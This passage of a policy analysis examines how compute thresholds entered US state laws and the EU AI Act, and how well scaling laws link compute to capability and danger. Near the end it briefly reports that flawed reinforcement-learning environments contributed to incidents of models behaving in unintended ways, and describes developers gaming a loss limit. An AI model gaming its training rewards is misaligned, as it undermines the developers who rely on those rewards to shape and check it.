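State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's bill, justified the threshold as "a clear way to exclude" many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Evaluators had already tested the publicly released models for highly hazardous abilities, he wrote, and the bill would not cover them. This argument is reasonable, and it relies on setting the threshold above models that people have tested, not on a scaling law.

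But it does rely on premise 5, because it assumes that the same compute will keep producing much the same abilities. A year earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had considered a similar approach, regulating only models expected to outperform those already shown to be safe. They pointed out that a more efficient algorithm or better data could make a new model riskier than a tested one that used more compute.

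Other people in the story disagreed about how useful the number was. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, called it "sort of the best thing we have". Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit lab, saw "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk. Hooker is also one of the white paper's 24 authors, so being listed as an author is little evidence of support for this particular option. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought people had proposed the measure in good faith, but that it was already becoming obsolete as developers did more with smaller models.

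Cost is the other documented consideration. A footnote in the white paper estimates that 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone. A developer with that much to spend can probably afford to comply with some rules, which the paper lists among the advantages of a compute threshold.

The white paper, the order, the Associated Press story and the state laws contain no derivation of 10^26 from a scaling law. Government staff may have made unpublished calculations. But a scaling law alone could not have produced the number, because the curve is smooth and has no distinctive point at 10^26. Someone would also have to decide at what loss a model becomes dangerous, and then read off the compute that produces that loss. Under the published Chinchilla constants, an error of only 0.046 in the dangerous loss could move the threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26.

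The evidence suggests that 10^26 was chosen because it was a round number, above the training compute of existing models, expensive to reach and easy to check. These are reasonable grounds for a temporary reporting threshold, but much weaker grounds for keeping the same number for years or attaching heavier duties to it.

### California's two bills

California tried to impose heavier duties on developers while the order was still in force. In August 2024, the Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and have a way to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

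SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices when training began. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

By the white paper's estimate, the compute and cost tests for a new model were about equally strict at first. If the price of computation then halved, 10^26 operations would cost $50 million, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 without meeting the cost test. Cheaper chips would thus have raised the effective threshold, while better training methods are a reason to lower it. Suppose, again with invented rates, that prices and the compute needed for a given ability both halved every year for three years. The bill would then cover only models above 8 × 10^26 operations,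 which is 64 times the 1.25 × 10^25 that would be enough for the abilities that had once taken 10^26.

The bill required a state agency to issue regulations setting a new compute threshold, with a board's approval, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the agency failed to act, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations. The agency could have raised the effective threshold as far as it liked, but it could not have lowered it below the amount of compute that $100 million would buy, because the $100 million test was in the statute itself. That dollar amount would have risen with inflation.

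Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened a working group on frontier models, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the National Law Review, the law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers must count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification. The order did not specify whether these later stages counted. Including them makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting up the training, but it also makes the legal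 count less comparable to the compute in the scaling laws, which describe only pre-training.

SB 53 has no cost test. Compute alone determines whether the law covers a developer, and revenue determines whether that developer has additional duties. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. "Large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue together with that of their affiliates was above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations therefore has only the basic duties, while a company with revenue of $50 billion whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has none.

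The duty to review the definition is weaker than in SB 1047. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update it by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Only the Legislature can change the number. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies and others. It must also consider how simple a definition is to apply, whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it.

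The stated aim of the review is to keep the term "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier of AI development, which is different from tracking danger. If the leading models come to use 10^28 operations, a definition that follows the frontier will move up, although a model trained with 10^26 will be no less dangerous than before. The Legislature recognised this when it found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

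### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. That version resembled SB 1047. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from them by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. This addition was important because distillation can make a model more capable than one would expect from its own training compute.

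An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act close to SB 53. The amended text uses California's $500 million revenue test and copies its definition of a frontier model almost word for word, so the definition no longer mentions distillation (New York State Senate, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 2028, a new state office must publish a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". These recommendations could lead to a new threshold, but the reporting requirement does not oblige anyone to review the existing one.

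Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same 10^26 threshold, the same rule about later training and the same revenue test. It goes further than California's law by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. Its review provision is like New York's, with a yearly report from 2029 that includes any recommended updates. A separate bill with the same title, introduced in February 2026, would have directed a state department to review the definitions, but the enacted law doesn't include that requirement.

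Federal policy has meanwhile taken another direction. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to identify the most worrying models through classified tests of their cyber abilities (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Some existing models now exceed the state threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note on the new Act, says only a handful of models were above 10^26 operations in mid-2026. It also cites a projection by unnamed analysts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are roughly right, a threshold that once covered only the next generation of models will soon cover many ordinary commercial ones, and the revenue test will play a larger part in deciding who has the heavier duties.

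### What happened to the scope conditions

Neither the order nor SB 53 keeps any of the main conditions in the form the scaling papers gave them. Neither text cites those papers, so the drafters arguably had no need to repeat their limits, but some provisions serve a similar purpose. The order's biological threshold allows for a difference in data, and a duty to update the number allows for changes in training methods. Neither text addresses the gap between the measured range and 10^26, or how well a developer divides its compute between model size and data.

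| Condition in the scaling papers | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The largest budget stated for the 2022 fits is 3 × 10^21 operations | Left out | Left out |
| The training data is text or code, without repetition in the 2022 runs | Replaced by "broad data" in the definition and a lower threshold for biological sequences | Replaced by "a broad data set" |
| The main results are for transformers | Left out | Left out |
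| Model size and amount of text suit the compute budget | Left out; the definition has only a minimum model size | Left out |
| Training methods stay comparable | Replaced by the Commerce Department's duty to set and update technical conditions | Replaced by yearly recommendations to the Legislature |
| Compute means pre-training compute | Left out; the order does not specify which stages count | Replaced by a total that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
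| The measured result is loss, not ability or danger | Replaced by dangerous abilities in the definition, but the interim rule uses compute alone | Left out of the definition; large developers assess catastrophic risk separately |

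## How 10^25 operations entered the EU AI Act

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, and it carries heavier duties. President Biden's order required companies to send reports to the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that offers a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in the EU must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU threshold became public in the last days of the negotiations over the AI Act, in December 2023, and the published explanations for it are brief.

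### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

One chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The company that puts such a model on the EU market, called its provider, must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply only to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

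Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model is therefore judged against other models, and the level it must reach will move as they advance. The definition names no particular ability, such as finding software flaws. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) calls the definition recursive. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capabilities.

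The Act uses compute as a stand-in for capability because nobody can rank a model before it exists. Under Article 51(2), in the version on the AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is above 10^25 operations. "Cumulative" means the count includes more than pre-training.

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 150 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. The 6ND shortcut gives 1.08 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Article 52(1) requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Companies reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main pre-training run starts. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits, here 1.1 × 10^25, and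 explain how the company estimated it.

Along with its notification, the company may try to rebut the presumption by arguing under Article 52(2) that, "exceptionally", its model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. It can try to show either that the model will not match the most advanced ones, or that it will match them but still pose no systemic risk. The second argument cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that is safe only with safeguards still poses the risk, and the company must keep managing that risk.

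The Commission can also put a model into the class by decision, whatever its compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its scores on benchmarks, its autonomy and its access to tools
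- its reach, with a high impact on the EU market presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users.

Carey notes that the Annex does not indicate how to weigh the criteria against each other. A provider whose model the Commission designates this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Finally, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that avoids reopening the whole law. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, calls the number an "initial threshold". According to the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This standard is demanding because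 it covers premises 3 and 4 of the argument for thresholds as well as the link between compute and loss.

### The negotiations of December 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use and required little of the companies that made the underlying models. ChatGPT was released days before the member states agreed on their joint position in December 2022. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article published soon after the final deal, reports that a threshold measured in operations entered the debate late.

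By then the negotiators were arguing about whether to regulate these models at all. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their AI companies, turned against binding rules in November and favoured a code of conduct. The Commission proposed a compromise in response, which kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that shortly before the final round on 6 December, the three governments still did not support the approach of Spain, which was chairing the member states' talks.

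On 7 December the number was in a written compromise document. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a report by the news site Euractiv, which had seen the document. Models above 10^25 operations would automatically count as "systemic", and a new annex would list criteria for designating other models. The negotiators reached political agreement the next day.

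*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the range under discussion as 10^21 to 10^26 operations, citing an analysis by The Future Society, a policy organisation. The two ends differ by a factor of 100,000. A threshold of 10^21 would have covered the largest model in the 2020 scaling paper, while 10^26 would have matched the US executive order and probably covered nothing on the market. Such a wide range suggests that the people proposing thresholds were not deriving them from a curve relating compute to danger.

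Three days after the deal, Commission officials briefed journalists. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that they called 10^25 an initial threshold, chosen to capture the frontier models of the day. They also said lawmakers had not discussed whether OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would fall under it. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* concluded from the same briefing that it was completely unclear who the stricter rules were meant for.

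An outside estimate from the same days suggests that the number roughly captured the frontier, as intended, although it was oddly chosen without discussion of which models were there. Hacker (2023), a law professor, wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25. He thought this was too few and wanted a threshold of 10^24, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He cited an estimate that compliance at that level would cost about 1% of a model's development budget.

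A rough calculation supports his placement of GPT-4. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), is an expert study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. It repeats a report that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 processors. It also states that large training runs usually last two to four months and that chips reach 20% to 60% of their rated speed. These figures give a total between 8 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^25 operations, so most of the range lies above the threshold.

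Later explanations agree with the officials' account. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, states that the purpose of 10^25 is to capture the most advanced models. What appears to be an earlier version, on the Dutch site Privacy-Web, adds that models trained with more compute tend to be more powerful. This combines premises 1 and 3 without any conditions. Erben and colleagues, including Lennart Heim of Heim and Koessler, write that the threshold was "likely established" to capture models at or above the level of the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. They had to infer this purpose even though they were working for the Commission's own research service.

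The JRC had supported the legislative process since 2020, so its staff may have commented on the number privately. But according to the study's editors, the JRC began its technical study of the chapter on general-purpose models only after the December 2023 agreement, and one clear conclusion was that more scientific work was needed.

Other explanations have less evidence behind them. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues had offered 10^26 as an example five months earlier, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* treats the EU rule as adopting that simple approach. This plausibly explains why the EU used a compute threshold, but not why it set the threshold ten times lower. A threshold that only a few companies crossed may also have made binding rules easier for France, Germany and Italy to accept. That fits the sequence of events, but none of these accounts gives it as a reason.

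The American drafters had placed their threshold just above the leading models of late 2023, and the best-supported reading is that the EU negotiators placed theirs just below them. The tenfold difference therefore need not reflect any disagreement about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

Scaling research entered this debate mostly as an objection to the threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites both scaling papers to argue that smaller models trained on more data were catching up with larger ones, so a threshold in operations would "decay over time". It wrongly credits Kaplan and colleagues with the finding that large models were undertrained, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues. It also mistakenly defines FLOPs as a measure of speed, as the Associated Press story on the American threshold did.

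### The second number, 10^23

The Act gives no precise test for whether a model is general-purpose. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. Recital 98 adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify, but it does not define "large".

In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, proposed a test for which models count as general-purpose in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. A model that could generate text or images would be presumed general-purpose, unless shown otherwise, if its training took more than 10^22 operations. The office regarded this amount as typical for models with a billion parameters. It based the figure on four models, whose training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 operations, a factor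 of 40.

The final guidelines of July 2025 raised the figure to 10^23. In a footnote, the Commission explains that it no longer considered several of the earlier examples representative, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them only for research. It dropped the two smallest models from the list. The two that remained from April already centred on about 10^23, so the tenfold increase came from a decision about which models to count. *The Stack's Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might reach it.

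The reference models also show how far developers had moved from compute-optimal training. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations only after about 17 trillion tokens, or some 17,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the Chinchilla recipe. Under that recipe, the same 10^23 operations would train a model of about 29 billion parameters on 580 billion tokens. The published Chinchilla constants predict a loss of 2.13 for the small model and 2.01 for the large one. That gap of about 5% is as large as the predicted gain from increasing compute tenfold, from 10^23 to 10^24. The prediction for the small model extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula, but it illustrates how much models with the same operation count can differ. The Commission presents combining model size and data into one number as an advantage because providers can estimate it easily.

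To pass the final test, a model must meet the compute threshold and also either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission argues that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. A chess program or a weather model trained with 10^24 operations therefore falls outside the class, while a chatbot trained with a tenth as many can fall inside it.

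The final text calls this an "indicative criterion" rather than a presumption, and allows exceptions in both directions. A model above 10^23 is excluded if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model still counts as a general-purpose model below 10^23. One example in the guidelines still uses the April test. It treats a program that sharpens images as meeting the criterion because it generates images, although the July test requires *text-to-image* generation. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the program is excluded anyway for being too narrow.

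The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, while the 10^23 figure is in guidelines that do not bind providers and that the Commission can revise without a delegated act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### What became of the scaling papers' conditions

The Act takes more account of the uncertainty than the American texts do. Its presumption is rebuttable, which allows for an imperfect correlation between compute and capability. Article 51(3) lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to change the threshold, which corresponds to the condition that training methods stay comparable. Annex XIII includes data quality, which the American definitions leave out.

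Each of these provisions does less than the condition it resembles. Annex XIII guides the Commission's decisions to designate individual models, but it does not adjust the 10^25 threshold for the quality of a provider's data. Two companies that each train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, one on carefully selected text and the other on unfiltered web pages, are in the same legal position unless the Commission designates one of the models.

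The instruction to follow the state of the art is also ambiguous. Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that might require a change to the threshold: better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware brings more models above it, which is a reason to raise it if the class is only for the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues found the same conflict and asked the regulators to decide which goal they were pursuing. They chose to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommended a threshold of 10^26 for that goal. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

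Article 51 sets no condition on architecture and doesn't require model size and data to suit the compute budget. Both appear in the guidelines as evidence for a rebuttal. The Commission strongly advises a provider contesting the presumption to submit the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples, training techniques and method of data selection. An official could use this information to work out how far the model is from compute-optimal.

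The EU rules leave out the range of compute over which the original scaling laws were fitted. Even the lower EU figure, 10^23, is about 33 times the largest budget that Hoffmann and colleagues state for their fits. The guidelines cite Kaplan and colleagues only for the 6ND formula, not for any link between compute and capability. Omitting the range matters less for the original choice of 10^25, when people could directly examine existing models near that level, than for the assumption that later models at 10^25 will resemble those of 2023.

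### Who has to prove what

A researcher who extends a scaling law beyond its scope conditions has to show that it still holds. The AI Act's presumption reverses this burden, so the provider has to show that compute is misleading for its model. The Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It will also consider as evidence how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 operations, even though the provider is disputing the relevance of compute.

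Putting the burden on the provider makes sense because it knows its data and methods and the regulator does not. But the timing makes the burden heavier, since a provider that can foresee crossing the threshold must notify before training, and it presents its arguments with the notification. Erben and colleagues point out that the demonstration may be difficult when the model does not exist yet, and suggest comparisons with existing models. The Commission also accepts forecasts of benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses".

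A company that wants to leave the class can therefore use scaling laws in the EU procedure. This use is better justified than basing a universal threshold on them, because the company can fit a curve to small models that share the planned model's data, architecture and training methods, and extrapolate only as far as its next run. It still has to predict benchmark scores from the loss.

Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The guidelines provide for later reassessment of models the Commission has designated, but describe no similar reassessment when a provider fails to rebut the presumption.

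The relative definition of high-impact capabilities should make rebuttals easier over time. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations was near the frontier in 2023. If the leading models use a hundred times as much, its provider has a strong case that it is no longer among the most advanced. But the rebuttal procedure is meant for exceptions, and the number of models above the threshold may be growing too fast for it. Carey put the number at around 25 in 2025. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which mainly shows how uncertain they were. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

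Suppose better methods let a company match the most advanced models with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. On the Commission's reading, the model belongs to the class, and the provider's duties begin, as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. But the duty to notify depends on the compute threshold or a related rule for modified models, at least until a delegated act adds other tests. The company would therefore have to recognise its own duties, and the Commission would have to discover the model without a notification. This makes the presumption least useful for models that are capable because of better data, architecture or training methods, which the missing conditions covered.

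Outsiders would find it hard to tell how often rebuttals succeed. Article 52(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A model could be absent from the list because its provider rebutted the presumption, because the model was below the threshold, or because the provider never notified the Commission.

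## From lower loss to ability, and from ability to danger

Premise 3 is that lower loss means more capability, and premise 4 is that more capability means more danger. Kaplan and colleagues claimed neither. In the discussion section of their 2020 paper, they wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether further falls in loss would improve performance on useful language tasks. They compared the loss to an economy's total output, which can grow smoothly but does not show which technologies are behind the growth.

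*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) states premise 3 in the form that matters to regulators: scaling laws "roughly predict the capabilities generated by a given run", so a government can estimate from a model's inputs what kind of advance to expect. The paper cites both scaling papers in support, but Kaplan and colleagues measured only loss. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on many tasks, but mainly compared it with a model that had the same compute budget.

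### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, until accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. On the 57-subject test that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer scored no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better. Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences took a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, Google's PaLM.

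These jumps occurred at amounts of compute that differ by a factor of more than 100, and compute alone did not determine when they occurred. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters performed better than chance, while two models with more parameters and more training compute did not. If a dangerous ability appeared in a similar jump, tests on smaller models would not predict it.

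Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time answers correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token, it succeeds 11% of the time, rising to 35% at 90% per token and 90% at 99% per token. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

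To test this, they counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The improvement then looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives no credit for a partly correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. Wei and colleagues had themselves said that scoring might explain some of their results.

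The reply weakens the idea that models change abruptly inside, but it is less reassuring about danger. An attack on a computer network with nine correct steps out of ten may achieve nothing, so for many harms the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one. Longer tasks also make the rise steeper. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that is 95% reliable at each step completes it 0.6% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable completes it 37% of the time. A scaling law for average loss doesn't give the reliability per step, the number of steps or whether the model can recover from its mistakes, all of which are needed to forecast the rise.

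*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots task scores against loss instead of compute. Among the models trained for the paper, those with the same loss had about the same scores, whether a small model had reached that loss with a lot of text or a large one with less. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, even under smoother scoring rules. This is good evidence for premise 3, on the conditions that the models share their training data, divide text into tokens the same way, and have only been through pre-training.

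### Averages and single tasks

Developers have sometimes forecast task performance well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It also reports that some abilities remained hard to predict.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta (2024) went further and predicted a test score in two steps. It first used runs of up to 10^22 operations to predict how much probability a larger model would give to the correct answers on a multiple-choice science test. It then converted that into a predicted score, using the small runs and its older Llama 2 models. The forecast was only slightly too low for the target model, which had 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This test is valuable because few published tests of the whole chain from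 compute to ability go past the EU threshold. However, it covers only one exam, and Meta used its own data and methods throughout.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) tried to predict the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones, using results from eleven model families from many developers, covering five powers of ten in compute. For a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions of the average score on a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks were off by about 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points, which was still much better than chance. The error is smaller for the average score because some tasks come out above the forecast and others below, so their errors partly cancel.

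A later study, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), found even less regularity in single tasks. It reanalysed published results and found that performance followed a predictable curve in 39% of cases. In the others, performance jumped, got worse with scale, reversed direction, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the pattern completely. The 39% depends on which tasks were selected and how closely a result must follow a curve to count, so it does not estimate the chance that a given dangerous ability is predictable. But a good forecast for one task gives little reason to assume that the next task will be as predictable.

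*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can also reach a lower loss by becoming more confident, without becoming more accurate. For example, one model might give the right answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 51%. Its preferred answer is always correct, and its loss is 0.67. Another model might give the right answer a probability of 99% on four questions out of five and 30% on the fifth. It is wrong a fifth of the time, but its loss is only 0.25. Large language models rarely differ this much, but the example shows why a ranking by loss need not match a ranking by correct answers.

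### The perplexity exchange of 2026

The link between loss and ability became a practical policy question in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

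Pachocki's argument is close to premise 3. He thinks modern AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of his figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms per token, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text, so the figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

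Matching an ability to a loss is much easier after the ability has appeared than before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki forecasts "further transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't specify which.

OpenAI's figures also include a long period in which loss hardly moved while ability rose. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's results, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from post-training and from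 models that reason at length before answering. He also mentions doubts about the measurement, because OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small and the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

In his reply for Anthropic, Kaplan saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. To show the first, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these values:

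| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Much of the improvement in o1's and o3's scores comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training and doesn't change the pre-training loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

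The table is still consistent with a narrower version of premise 3, that lower loss may well go with more ability among models that have been through similar post-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came out before OpenAI built long reasoning into its main models, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. The premise fails when post-training differs. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss usually sets a minimum for what a model can do but no maximum, so a low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss is weak evidence that it isn't.

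The second drawback is that developers could cheat by changing their training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, though they might miss subtler ones.

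The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways nobody intended. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks for reward, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

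The two sides partly agree. As Larsen and colleagues note, Pachocki listed advances outside pre-training among the difficulties of his proposal, and he also wanted limits based on other measurements. Larsen and colleagues suspect that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they still favour a perplexity limit as one rule among several.

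A legal compute threshold requires an extra inference compared with Pachocki's proposal, because it uses compute to predict the loss that he would measure directly. But California and the EU both count the operations used for reinforcement learning, which is an advantage because o3's extra training would at least add to its official total.

### The same ability, more or less danger

Danger also depends on things outside the model. A model that finds flaws in software is just as useful to a company that wants to repair them as to an attacker. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends on who gets it first and how quickly defenders can install repairs. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The text may be the same for a marketing campaign and for a fraud, and the model has no information about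 which it is for.

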